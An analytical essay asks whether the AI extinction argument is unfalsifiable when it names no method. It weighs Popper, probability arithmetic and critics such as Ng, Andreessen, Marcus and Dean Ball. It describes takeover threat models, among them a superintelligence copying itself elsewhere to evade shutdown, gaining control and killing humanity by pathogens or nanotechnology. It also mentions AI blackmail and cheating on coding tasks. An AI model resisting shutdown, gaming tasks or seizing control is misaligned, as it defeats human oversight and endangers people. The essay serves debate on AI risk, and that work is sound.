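# Is the AI extinction argument unfalsifiable if it does not say how AI would kill us?

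## The extinction argument and the complaint that it names no method

The extinction argument is that AI much more capable than humans would probably kill everyone unless its developers made its goals safe first. It reached a wide public on May 30, 2023, when the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco released a one-sentence statement, as the computer scientist Dhanya Sridhar recounts. The signers wrote that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research laid much of the groundwork for today's AI.

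The signers did not say how AI would kill anyone, and many proponents of the argument have since declined to. Some say that no human can foresee the method, or that any example is only an illustration. Others say that publishing details would be dangerous. Critics answer that nobody can test a claim defended in these ways. Some call it unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would contradict it.

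In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew 150 million views, according to *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. The science writer Philip Ball pointed out in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that such warnings were old, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom had devoted a book to them in 2014. But general news outlets now took up the question of how AI would kill people. Axios ran Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) the day after Coxon's post, and the Chicago Sun-Times columnist Neil Steinberg asked in *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, "What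 are the specifics?"

### The argument in four steps

A representative statement of the argument is MIRI's *The Problem*, an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers have worked on the subject for two decades. Reduced to its skeleton, the argument runs:

1. AI becomes far more capable than humans.
2. Its goals conflict with human survival.
3. It has some means of killing everyone.
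4. It succeeds.

The first step concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. MIRI's researchers see no reason for progress to stop at the human level. They note that programs for the board game Go took only about a year to go from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest every time. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and an AI that can improve AI might speed up progress further.

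In step two, MIRI argues that an AI able to finish long, difficult projects must keep steering toward an outcome despite obstacles, as the chess program Stockfish keeps playing to win. People who might switch such an AI off or change its goals are then obstacles, and almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. Developers train these systems without designing their inner workings. MIRI expects the resulting goals to differ from the intended ones, much as natural selection favoured reproduction but produced creatures that like junk food.

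Steps three and four are easy to confuse. Step three is that an AI has a means, which is true if some route is open to it. A route is one broad way of physically killing or disabling humanity, such as an engineered pathogen, nuclear war or nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules). Step four is that the AI succeeds. To do so, it has to carry out its plan despite people who may notice, resist, hide or simply survive, and it has to reach all eight billion of them. A catastrophe that left a few million people alive would not meet step four, even though it would be the worst event in history.

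The conclusion needs every step, which makes the argument conjunctive at this level. The chance of the whole is a product:

P(extinction) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

Each factor is the chance of one step given that the earlier ones hold. MIRI's research leadership puts extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not intervene aggressively. For the product to exceed 0.9, every factor must exceed 0.9, and four equal factors would each have to exceed 0.974. Hubinger's 10% requires much less, since four equal factors of about 0.56 are enough. How much a proponent needs to show about method therefore depends on the probability they assert. At 10%, it may be enough that an AI could well find a means and could well succeed with it, while at 90% both must be close to certain. The physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human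 Extinction*, warns that multiplying guessed probabilities can mislead when the uncertainties are linked. The arithmetic is better suited to showing what an estimate commits someone to than to producing one.

The dispute over method is mainly about steps three and four. Gary Marcus's *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) is an unusually clear example. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI companies, does not believe that machines are trying to take over or that superintelligence has arrived yet, though he presumes it will. For the sake of argument, he grants both the motive and the superintelligence, sets aside the option of unplugging the machines, and asks how the two together would wipe out the whole species. He says he has never seen anyone in the other camp address this question in a sophisticated way. He adds that they are imagining a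 war between humans and machines but seem to know nothing about how wars work.

Steinberg found the same gap when he asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, his question. Gemini listed goal misalignment and loss of control, and wrote that an AI "neutralizes" the people in its way. "Again, how?" Steinberg wrote. Gemini had explained why an AI might want people gone and how it might gain power, but not how it would kill them.

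### The complaint in 2023

Within days of the one-sentence statement, Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI, complained that its signers had given "no tangible scenario" for extinction. His article, *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, which Freethink republished from The Conversation, is respectful toward the signers, many of whom he had met. He looked for a scenario on the Center for AI Safety's website and found eight broad categories of risk, including manipulation of the news and a gradual loss of humans' ability to govern themselves. Only weaponisation seemed to him capable of causing extinction, and the main concern there appeared to be chemical weapons, which are already illegal. He also recalled a Senate hearing two weeks earlier, at which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had to be asked twice to describe his worst fear and then spoke of "significant harm to the world".

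Cristianini made the mildest form of the complaint. He said that whoever asserts the extinction claim has the burden of spelling it out, partly because nobody can act on a generic alarm. He did not call the claim untestable, and one detailed scenario might have largely satisfied him.

In an essay that his venture capital firm, a16z, published on June 6, 2023, Marc Andreessen called the proponents' position "non-scientific" and asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. He reported that the main answer he heard was that he could not prove it won't happen. A detailed story of how AI would kill us would not have satisfied him, because he was asking for an observation, and a detailed story can be as untestable as a vague one.

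Andreessen is also an investor with a stake in the matter. On the day his essay appeared, Guzman (2023) noted in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’* that AI is core to many of the startups he backs. Andreessen tells readers to discount the statements of people who earn their living from AI safety, and the same reasoning applies to him, but his question is fair regardless of who asks it.

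Elsewhere in the essay he attacks step two, writing that AI has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. That objection is hard to reconcile with the charge that nothing could falsify the argument. If it turned out that even very capable AI never pursued an outcome against human wishes, step two would fail, and so would the argument. The argument also doesn't require AI to be alive. MIRI's researchers use "goal-oriented behaviour" to mean only that a system persistently changes the world in ways that bring about a particular long-term result.

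Andrew Ng, who helped start Google Brain and the online-course company Coursera, wrote in a June 2023 letter, *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, that he did not understand how AI could lead to extinction. He respected some of the people who thought it could, and he planned to talk to a few of them and report back. He did so in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, in the October 25 issue of his newsletter, The Batch (2023). Some people worried that a malicious person might use AI to make a bioweapon, and others that AI might wipe humans out inadvertently, as humans have wiped out other species. Ng found the arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". He wrote that they amounted to "it could happen", and that he could no more refute this than he could prove that radio waves from Earth will never lead hostile aliens here.

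Ng named none of the people he had asked and quoted none of their answers at length, so a reader cannot tell how much of the vagueness was in their answers. His bioweapon example gives a route to extinction, but the killer in it is a human, whereas the extinction argument concerns an AI whose own goals conflict with human survival. His comparison with extinct species is closer to the argument but gives no route.

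Constantin reports that Ng told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that the odds of AI causing human extinction were roughly one in 10 million over a century. Ng's October letter does not support a figure that low. Vague answers are a good reason to remain unpersuaded, but odds of one in 10 million require a positive reason to think that at least one of the four steps almost certainly fails.

Ng still rejects the argument. In *The Psychology of AI Doom* (The Batch, 2024), he described takeover scenarios as "based less on science than science fiction". In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (March 2026), he wrote that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction "even if I deeply disagree", and that the AI community had beaten back their argument. His evidence was a British study of which messages turn the public against AI, which has no bearing on whether the argument is sound.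 Another 2026 letter, *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, puts extinction among "science-fiction narratives", and in September he told Bloomberg TV much the same.

Neither of the 2026 letters repeats the complaint about vague answers, but Ng indicates what sort of case persuades him. He accepts cyberattack as a legitimate risk because Anthropic's Mythos model had become much better at finding software flaws, which attackers could exploit before defenders repaired them. People had already seen this capability in use, and the path from it to harm was short and explicit.

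### Four charges and three replies

Critics often run together four charges that can be true or false independently of one another.

Andreessen's objection is that nobody can test the claim, and the start-up Mechanize later made the same objection central to an essay. Ng's remark about proving a negative is similar. "There is some way for an AI to kill everyone" is a claim that something exists, and the philosopher Karl Popper held that no search, however long, can refute a bare claim of that form. Davila Montenegro asks only that a credible forecast come with its assumptions and an explanation of which observations would change it.

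The charge of abandoning examples is about how proponents argue. A proponent offers a route to extinction, a critic rebuts it, and the proponent answers that the argument never depended on it. A critic who makes this charge concedes that proponents do offer examples, and so cannot also complain that they offer none. Marcus's objection is closer to this charge than to Cristianini's. He calls the scenario in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, the best attempt he has seen, but finds it weak and unconvincing. The two sides dispute whether a weak scenario weakens the argument.

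If proponents say that they know of methods too dangerous to describe, outsiders cannot check those methods. Andreessen flatly denied that the people sounding the alarm have any "secret knowledge". But secrecy does not make a claim unfalsifiable, since people with access to it may be able to test it, and making a claim public does not guarantee that anyone can.

The policy writer Dean Ball has argued that the inference "it is superintelligent, so it would find a way" is circular. How strong this objection is depends on the definition of superintelligence. MIRI defines it as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including military ones. Under that definition, the ability to defeat humanity is nearly part of being superintelligent, so step three adds little to step one. But step one is then much harder to establish, because an AI that outdid everyone at mathematics, programming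 and science would not yet qualify. If superintelligence means only superiority at mental tasks, step one is easier to support, but a separate argument is needed to show that such an AI would have a means of killing everyone. A proponent who uses the narrower definition to defend step one and the broader one to infer step three has made the mistake that critics allege.

Proponents have three main replies. First, they say the argument is disjunctive at step three, meaning that any one of many routes would be enough, so rebutting one does not rebut the others. Second, they say an outcome can be predictable even when the method is not, as a beginner can be sure of losing to Stockfish without foreseeing its moves. Third, they say a detailed account of how to kill everyone would be an information hazard, true information whose spread could help someone cause harm, so a responsible person would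 not share it. But nobody could publish a method that no human can foresee, so a proponent who gives both the second and third replies must have different methods in mind for each.

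## What "unfalsifiable" means for a claim that some method exists

When Andreessen asked what would falsify the extinction argument, he was using a test from the philosopher Karl Popper, who set it out in 1934 in the book later published in English as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. To separate science from everything else, Popper proposed that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. The law of conservation of energy passes this test. It implies that no perpetual motion machine exists, so a single working one would refute it.

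An observation can verify a bare claim that something exists but can never falsify it. One white raven would prove that there are white ravens, but no observation could prove that there are none, since nobody can search all of space and time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* makes the same point with unicorns, noting that failing to see one in a particular place does not show that there are none elsewhere.

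In his later book *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper gave the example of a claim that there is a finite series of Latin couplets that will make the devil appear at once if someone recites it in the right manner at the right time and place. A successful recital would prove the claim, but a failed one would not refute it, because the speaker may have chosen the wrong verses or the wrong hour. Popper thought the claim was false but held that no observation could show this.

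"There is some way for an AI to kill everyone" has the same form. If M(x) means "an AI could kill everyone by method x", the claim and its denial are:

∃x M(x): some method exists

∀x ¬M(x): no method exists

A critic who shows that one kind of engineered pathogen would leave survivors has ruled out only that method. Others remain, including ones nobody has thought of. So the claim that some method exists is unfalsifiable on its own, and Andreessen is right about that.

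But Popper did not think that unfalsifiable claims were false or meaningless. He pointed out that atomism began as an untestable myth and later became part of physics. He also applied his point only to *isolated* existence claims. Chemists failed to find element 72, now called hafnium, until Niels Bohr used his theory to predict several of its properties, so they knew what to look for. "There is a sea serpent" becomes testable if we add "now on view in the British Museum". Saying how AI would kill us also makes the extinction claim easier to test. "Some engineered pathogen could kill everyone" is still an existence claim, but it covers far fewer possibilities, and epidemiologists know a good deal about them.

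A critic can also attack an existence claim with a general law. Physicists haven't inspected every machine ever built, but they reject perpetual motion because it would violate the conservation of energy, a well-tested law. A comparable law about human survival would rule out every extinction method, including those nobody has named. In Scientific American, a RAND Corporation scientist described his team's hypothesis that humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for AI to wipe out with any tools it might have. This is the right kind of claim to set against "there is some way", but it is far less well tested than the conservation of energy.

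### Unfalsifiable, untestable in advance, or unsupported

Proponents usually claim more than that a method exists. "If anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies" is a falsifiable prediction, because people still being alive long after someone built superintelligence would contradict it. It is also a bold prediction, which Popper considered a merit because a theory that rules out more is easier to refute if it is wrong.

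One way a proponent could still protect the prediction from failure is to set no deadline, so that they can always say the end has not come yet. In *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, the Substack writer internetofbugs complains that proponents who miss a date just move it, and cites *AI 2027*, a scenario whose forecasters now expect events to take longer. This example supports the complaint less than it seems to, because revising a forecast is normal, and changing the expected arrival date of powerful AI does not change the claim about what happens after it arrives. But if someone kept postponing the date forever, their claim could never fail.

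The other way is to adjust the definition of superintelligence. If people survived, a proponent could say that the AI was not superintelligent. MIRI's definition makes this easy because it includes military ability, so an AI that attacked humanity and lost would not qualify. To keep the prediction falsifiable, a proponent has to specify beforehand what would count as superintelligence and how long people would have to survive to refute the prediction.

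Even then, nobody would be left to record a success. Humans can observe this prediction failing but can never observe it coming true.

Critics who assert that no method exists have a related problem. Their claim is universal, so on Popper's rule it is more scientific than the claim that some method exists. But only a working method would refute it beyond dispute, and fully demonstrating one would be a catastrophe. The RAND team partly avoided this by hypothesising that nobody can *describe* a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. A good enough description would refute that hypothesis without a catastrophe.

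Many proponents give a probability instead of a flat prediction, and no single outcome strictly contradicts a probability between 0 and 1. Survival can still count against it. Suppose that superintelligence arrives, the agreed period passes and everyone is alive. Compare the view that extinction had a 90% chance with the view that it had almost none:

new odds = old odds × P(survival | 90% view) / P(survival | near-zero view) = old odds × 0.1 / 1

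Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now favour the near-zero view by ten to one. If the pessimistic view had put extinction at 10%, the ratio would be 0.9, and survival would hardly change anyone's mind. Survival would therefore count far more against the view of MIRI's leaders, who put extinction above 90%, than against that of Hubinger, who puts it just above 10%.

The word "unfalsifiable" covers at least three complaints. A claim is unfalsifiable in principle if no possible observation would contradict it. It is untestable in advance if the observation that would settle it can come only after people have had to decide what to do. It is merely unsupported if people could gather evidence on it now but its defenders have not produced enough.

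| Claim | What would contradict it | What would confirm it | Which complaint fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some method exists | No single observation, though a well-tested general law could rule it out | A method that works | Unfalsifiable in principle |
| If anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies | People still alive after an agreed period | Extinction, with nobody left to record it | Untestable in advance |
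| No method exists | A method that works | No single observation | Untestable in advance |
| A particular named route could kill everyone | Evidence that the route would leave survivors | Evidence about the route, gathered without using it | Unsupported, until someone supplies the evidence |

Critics often move between these complaints without saying so. In the Mechanize essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call Yudkowsky and Soares's theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence, not earlier systems. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. So their complaint is that the theory can't be tested in advance, and it is more about the goals that training produces (step two) than the means of killing.

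Barnett and colleagues also argue that existing evidence counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. They write that people rarely catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, though the theory would most naturally predict such plots. They also think the misbehaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares list, such as blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, looks human rather than alien. If these observations count against the theory, it is falsifiable, and the two criticisms are consistent only if the charge of unfalsifiability means that Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpret the theory whenever evidence goes against it. Elsewhere, Barnett and colleagues compare the suspicion that friendly AI systems are hiding murderous motives to the suspicion that a coworker's homemade cookies are poisoned. But a laboratory could test the cookies, so the problem with that suspicion is lack of evidence.

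The essay by internetofbugs has the same tension. Its author writes that no evidence could affect the proponents' predictions, then argues from chaos theory that no AI could foresee how humanity would respond to an attack, so it could not be sure of winning. If that argument worked, it would refute the predictions. It may well count against certainty of success, but it does not show that no method exists, because an AI would not need to foresee humanity's response if its method worked before anyone could respond.

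Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes only the third complaint. The reviewer says that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence and that the book offers thought experiments and unexamined premises instead. A reader can agree with all of this and still think the claim is testable.

Evidence can also change how probable a claim is without being able to refute it. *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence* includes the complaint that whenever someone rules out one route to extinction, another is proposed, so no amount of evidence will ever be enough. It also includes the reply that even if the theory were unfalsifiable, enough evidence could in principle change how probable people think it is. Popper would have disagreed. He argued that in an infinite universe almost any existence claim is nearly certain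 to be true somewhere, so failed searches cannot make it less probable, and he took this as a reason not to judge such claims by probability at all. But his argument depends on the universe being infinite, and an AI that wants to kill everyone on Earth can use only the matter and energy within its reach. If a thorough search through the most likely methods found none that worked, that should lower anyone's estimate of the probability that such a method exists.

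### Nielsen's two questions

Arguments about method tend to turn into arguments about how powerful a superintelligence would be. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) shows how this happens. It assesses three common objections to the extinction argument: that it distracts from present harms, that the real danger is human frailty, and that humans will have several chances to intervene. Its answer to the last objection bears on falsifiability and the burden of proof, though none of the three is about either.

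Critics who make that objection say, among other things, that people could just switch the machine off. Swoboda and colleagues reply using Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, under which an AI must greatly outperform humans "in virtually all domains of interest". They expect such an AI to foresee a shutdown and copy itself elsewhere beforehand, because those domains include planning and persuasion. They mention some particular means, such as hacking and trading on financial markets, but their argument rests mostly on the definition, which is the circularity Dean Ball complained of.

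They find a similar fault in the argument from human frailty. Its defenders could describe every counterexample as another case of frailty, which would make their thesis trivially true and "completely uninformative". The reply "a superintelligence would find a way round it" is uninformative for the same reason if a proponent gives it to every objection.

The scientist Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, offers a way out. He believes that the risk is real, but he thinks it reasonable for people to be sceptical when proponents grant an AI "Godlike capabilities". So he asks readers to forget about AI and imagine an all-knowing oracle. Could the oracle give a bright teenager simple instructions for building a device that would destroy the world, with $10,000, a month's work and nobody noticing? Nielsen calls such instructions a recipe for ruin. Whether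 one exists is a question about physics and today's technology. Whether an AI could find it is a separate question:

P(an AI finds a recipe) = P(a recipe exists) × P(an AI finds one | a recipe exists)

On whether a recipe exists, Nielsen argues that great destruction need not take much energy if the process spreads by itself. In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, a fictional form of ice called ice-nine turns any water it touches into more ice-nine, so one crystal is enough to freeze the oceans. People sometimes reply that if ice-nine were possible, the molecules in the sea would have formed it by chance long ago. Nielsen finds this only partly reassuring, because even a moderately complicated arrangement of molecules can be extremely unlikely ever to have arisen by chance, and a designer could make one deliberately.

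He also has a partial precedent. About 2.4 billion years ago, some bacteria evolved a new form of photosynthesis and filled the air with oxygen, which was probably poisonous to much of the life then on Earth. This shows that a small self-copying thing can transform a planet, but the change took far longer than any attack on humanity could, and plenty of life survived.

Nielsen writes that even a superintelligence might greatly speed up science and still not discover any recipes for the foreseeable future. He expects thought alone to achieve the most where scientists already have very accurate theories, and the least where the facts are accidents of history, as in medicine. For example, nobody could deduce from pure theory that human beings use DNA, so scientists had to learn it by observation. He also remarked that a superintelligence in 1800 could not have thought its way to nuclear weapons.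 The writer Gwern Branwen answered that the sun was enough to suggest that very large explosions were possible. Both may be right, since evidence that such explosions are possible doesn't show how to build a weapon.

Once the two questions are separated, a proponent cannot cite AI's intelligence to show that a recipe is physically possible, because no amount of intelligence will find a recipe that does not exist. Nor can a critic reject that possibility by calling superintelligence a fantasy, since the oracle question is not about AI. The second question is more open to evidence than the first, because researchers can observe how much AI discovers by thought alone and how much still requires laboratory work.

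But the first question is still whether a recipe exists, and the evidence is thin. Nielsen relies partly on conversations with imaginative scientists, quite a few of whom find a recipe plausible, and he warns that a compelling story can still be false. When he asked on Twitter what a single electron of absurdly high energy would do to the Earth, even people with relevant expertise disagreed.

His recipe is also cheaper than the extinction argument requires. He chose a teenager's budget because he worries about what people would do with such knowledge, even without a hostile AI. A superintelligence with money, factories and willing or deceived helpers could use a method that no teenager could afford. A cheap recipe would make step three much easier to believe, but step three may be true even if no such recipe exists.

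### The burden of proof

Ng compared refuting the extinction argument to proving a negative, and internetofbugs objected to being told to take predictions seriously "because we can't prove those predictions can't happen". Both are right that our failure to disprove a claim, such as the claim that devil-summoning couplets exist, does not support it.

The mathematician Haggstrom (2017) argues that sceptics misuse the same point. He coined the word "vulgopopperian" for someone who knows a little Popper and uses it to put the whole burden of proof on whichever hypothesis they dislike. He applied it to two Gothenburg colleagues, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, who had criticised his worries about superintelligence at a seminar. By his account, they treated superintelligence like a non-white swan. Until someone produces one, they held, people may assume that humans cannot build it this century,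 and any evidence to the contrary shows a "mere logical possibility".

Haggstrom then imagines an equally stubborn opponent who insists that humans *can* build it unless someone identifies a provable obstacle. He sees the two positions as symmetrical and would weigh the rival hypotheses on equal terms. His case concerns step one, but the same reasoning applies to step three, where there is no more reason to assume by default that no method exists than to assume that some method does.

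The disagreement continued on Facebook, where someone asked whether even a small probability of superintelligence might deserve attention, given the stakes. Dubhashi answered that he also ignored the non-zero probability of a black hole at CERN destroying the world. Haggstrom replied that physicists had analyzed the black hole scenario and published strong arguments that its probability was tiny, while nobody had done the same for AI. Dubhashi asked whether one has to compute the probability of every crazy scenario before calling something else more pressing, and he asked where the evidence was.

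The same reply applies to Ng's comparison with hostile aliens. He dismisses the aliens because he thinks they are very improbable, not because he has a proof.

People who have to decide under risk also need a probability, and they can act without a proof. Homeowners buy fire insurance without proving that their house will burn. In the simplest version, a precaution is worth taking if

reduction in probability × size of the loss > cost of the precaution

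With eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, while Ng's figure of one in 10 million means 800. Both probabilities are compatible with "it could happen" and "nobody can prove it won't", so neither phrase helps anyone decide what to do.

A well-known weakness of the formula is that a large enough loss makes almost any fantasy worth acting on. Under the formula, even a tiny probability that reciting certain Latin couplets would end the world might justify a ban on Latin verse. The answer to Dubhashi's question therefore has to be that a probability needs grounds before anyone multiplies by it. Precautions also have downsides. Ng writes in The Batch that some high school students did not want to work in AI because they had heard it might lead to human extinction, and he fears that a licensing system would hold back open-source software.

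It is also unclear where the probability would come from. Hinton has put it at 10% to 20%, but Scribner quotes him as saying that anyone who offers such numbers is "just making a wild guess". Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, who signed the 2023 statement, told Fortune (2026) that the risk is "not zero" and that any more precise figure would be a guess. Nielsen dislikes the idea of a probability of doom because the outcome depends on people's choices, and a single number makes it sound inevitable.

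*MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* quotes a passage from the blog Marginal Revolution that treats this uncertainty as a reason to worry less. The blogger argues that nobody can foresee the distant future, and that people who dwell on it talk themselves into pessimism because destruction is much easier to describe than survival. But being unable to foresee the future does not make it safe. People may well have this bias, but it would justify lowering an inflated estimate of the risk, not setting it to zero.

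Bengio drew the opposite lesson before a Canadian parliamentary committee (proceedings on openparliament.ca). "Nobody has a crystal ball," he said, so governments should fund research that helps them see further ahead and should make sure to avoid the catastrophic cases. He added that there were computer science arguments for how each of these cases could happen, but he was short of time and did not give them.

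His advice works for cheap measures. Research into the risk is probably worth funding if the risk is 10%, and quite possibly if it is far lower. His advice doesn't work for a worldwide halt to AI development, which could be obviously right at 90% and absurd at one in 10 million. Anyone who wants a measure that drastic has to defend an estimate of the probability, and so does anyone who rules it out because they think the risk is negligible.

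## When a rebutted example is called a placeholder

Proponents of the extinction argument who name a way AI could kill us often add that it is only a placeholder to illustrate the argument. That is reasonable if they say so at the outset, but the charge of abandoning examples applies if they say so only after a rebuttal.

One possible name for this complaint is "motte-and-bailey", a term from the philosopher Nicholas Shackel's 2005 paper on postmodernist writing. A motte-and-bailey castle has a tower on a mound (the motte), which is easy to defend but unpleasant to live in, and an enclosed yard (the bailey), where people would rather be. The inhabitants retreat to the tower during an attack and return to the yard afterward. People argue in the same way if they make a bold claim, retreat to a modest one when challenged, and return to the bold one once the critic has gone. For example, someone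 might claim that reality is a social construction, say under questioning only that society shapes our beliefs about reality, and later repeat the original claim.

In the dispute over method, the bold claim would be that one vividly described route would almost certainly kill everyone, and the modest claim would be that something would work. But step three of the extinction argument only ever needed the modest claim, which is also at least as probable as any version that names a route:

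P(some route works) ≥ P(nanotechnology works)

A proponent of the extinction argument who moves from one particular route to extinction to routes in general has not yet done anything wrong, just as a prosecutor who is wrong about the murder weapon may still be right about who the killer is.

Calling a rebutted example a placeholder becomes a motte-and-bailey if "something would almost certainly work" turns into "something might work". The first claim needs a strong defence, while the second is easy to defend but cannot support an estimate of 90%. One critic in an online debate used Shackel's term about AI to object to this change in confidence, rather than a change in the proposed route to extinction. The critic accepted that advanced AI could be dangerous, as human cloning could be, but said the claim that doom is *likely* needs much stronger evidence.

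A related complaint is that another route always replaces a rebutted one. It can be called "whack-a-mole", after the arcade game in which a new mole pops up each time the player hits one. Part of the complaint is about effort, since an expert may need weeks to rebut a route that anyone can propose in a sentence.

Whether a long run of rebutted examples should reassure us depends on why they failed. Inventors have proposed perpetual motion machines for centuries and none has worked, so physicists expect the next one to fail too. But software engineers who have repaired fifty security flaws expect to find another, because each of the fifty would have let an attacker in. Rebuttals are therefore more reassuring if they show that the proposed routes to extinction could never have worked than if the routes would have worked until somebody closed them off.

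### What Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example was for

The best-known example in this dispute is Yudkowsky's suggestion that a superintelligence could quickly develop nanotechnology and use it to kill everyone. He has made it often, including in the Time magazine article in which he said governments should be willing to bomb rogue data centers.

In 2022, Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, in which he explained why he usually chose this example. He wrote that people had analyzed in some detail what nanotechnology could physically achieve, and that the resulting lower bounds were "sufficient to carry the point". He called the scenario his "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful intelligence would kill everyone if it had no wish to avoid it. In other words, a superintelligence could do at least this much and would probably find a better method.

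The example had to show more than how an AI could kill people, because Yudkowsky was arguing that a powerful enough AI, given a reasonable connection to the outside world, would easily gain "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". An AI that killed everyone would lose the people who run its power stations and make its chips. Nanotechnology that could copy itself might solve both problems, possibly before anyone noticed.

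Yudkowsky also treated news about the route as relevant to the argument. He recalled that critics used to ask how he knew that even a superintelligence could predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, which is called the protein folding problem. He said this question became less common after AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that accurately predicts the shapes of many proteins. This was a fair point in his favour, because the obstacle the critics had named turned out to be surmountable. By the same reasoning, finding a new obstacle on the route has to count against his argument.

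### Four jobs an example can do

Suppose that someone says a burglar could get into your house and mentions the kitchen window. They might mean any of four things:

- **Illustration.** They want to explain what sort of break-in they have in mind, and any other window would have done as well.
- **Proof of possibility.** They have seen that the window is unlocked, which shows that there is at least one way in.
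- **Lower bound.** They could climb through it themselves, so a professional burglar could do at least that.
- **Evidence of likelihood.** They think that the unlocked window makes a burglary more probable than you had supposed.

Now suppose you find that the window has bars on it. The illustration still works, because you still understand what a break-in is. The proof fails, so you no longer know that there is a way in, although there may be one. The lower bound falls to whatever else an amateur could manage. A professional might still get in, but "even I could do it" is no longer a reason to think so. If the window had made you more worried about burglary, you should now be less worried.

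The last of these follows from the rules of probability. Let H be the claim that AI would kill everyone and R the claim that a particular route works. Then

P(H) = P(R) × P(H | R) + P(not R) × P(H | not R)

Your confidence in H is a weighted average of what it would be if you learned that the route works and what it would be if you learned that it doesn't. If learning that the route works would raise your confidence, learning that it doesn't must lower it. So if an example raised your confidence when someone offered it, a rebuttal of that example must lower your confidence. Offering or rebutting a pure illustration should leave your confidence unchanged.

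If you thought extinction had a 20% chance, and a detailed account of how AI could kill us with nanotechnology raised your estimate to 40%, a decisive rebuttal of that account should bring you most of the way back to 20%. A rebuttal that only makes the route doubtful should lower your estimate less, and the size of the drop also depends on what other routes remain. Unrelated evidence might raise your estimate at the same time, but you should still count the rebuttal.

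An example is hard to keep purely illustrative, because detail makes a story more convincing even when it makes the story less probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1983. They asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people that year, and others how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, although the first question already included floods caused by a California earthquake. A proponent who describes everyone falling dead at the same moment will probably raise some listeners' estimates of the risk, even when the description is only meant as an illustration. If the example fails, those listeners should lower their estimates again, even if the proponent never relied on it.

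### Ball's objection and the replies to it

In his 2026 essay *2023*, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, objected to the nanotechnology example. He wrote that he disagreed with it more fundamentally than with the remark about bombing data centers. He would "support banning AI development too" if he believed an AI could go overnight from today's knowledge of molecular engineering to complete mastery. He does not believe this because he thinks no amount of intelligence can replace slow and expensive experiments.

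Unusually for a critic, Ball has named a claim that would change his mind about policy if someone showed it to be true, so a proponent who wants to persuade him knows where to start.

One online reply to Ball did not take up the offer. Its author allowed that Ball might be right about nanotechnology but said that such claims were "not load-bearing" in any story of how AI might become dangerous, and that Yudkowsky had described other scenarios that did not need them. But they were load-bearing in at least one story, because Yudkowsky chose nanotechnology in 2022 on the grounds that its lower bounds were enough to carry his point.

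The claim that the example was only a placeholder may be true of the reply's own story, in which AI resembles a tiger cub that cannot hurt its owner yet. The author asks us to imagine a future with a billion robots, in which AI runs the military, the biology laboratories and most of the economy, and says that an AI in that position could plainly kill us. Someone can believe this without believing that AI could develop nanotechnology overnight. If the author's confidence never depended on the nanotechnology example, rebutting it gives the author no reason to be less confident.

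But the tiger story describes a different danger from the one Ball was discussing. The events in it take years and happen in full view, and people have to hand over control of one institution after another. Ball said he would support a ban if AI could make the leap *overnight*, and a slow scenario is no evidence that it could. One reader of the reply noticed this difference and observed that people who expect a gradual process are much more willing to let development continue, because they expect to have time to solve the problems.

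Other readers doubted that giving AI control of armies and laboratories would kill everyone. The author responded with engineered pathogens, crop failures, drones and extreme warming, one after another, and asked what was impossible about that. This is close to meeting each objection with a new example, and the question wrongly puts the burden of proof on the doubters. Each of these events can be possible while the whole sequence, through to the death of the last survivor, remains improbable.

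A second reply does better by leaving out Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example, neither defending nor disowning it. In *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, the Substack writer Alon quotes Ball's list of obstacles to taking over the world: capital, unpredictable complex systems, hidden knowledge and human oversight. He answers them one at a time, mostly with real cases. On hidden knowledge, for instance, he points out that Soviet spies thoroughly penetrated the Manhattan Project, one of the most closely guarded secrets of its time. But he has not met Ball's condition for supporting a ban.

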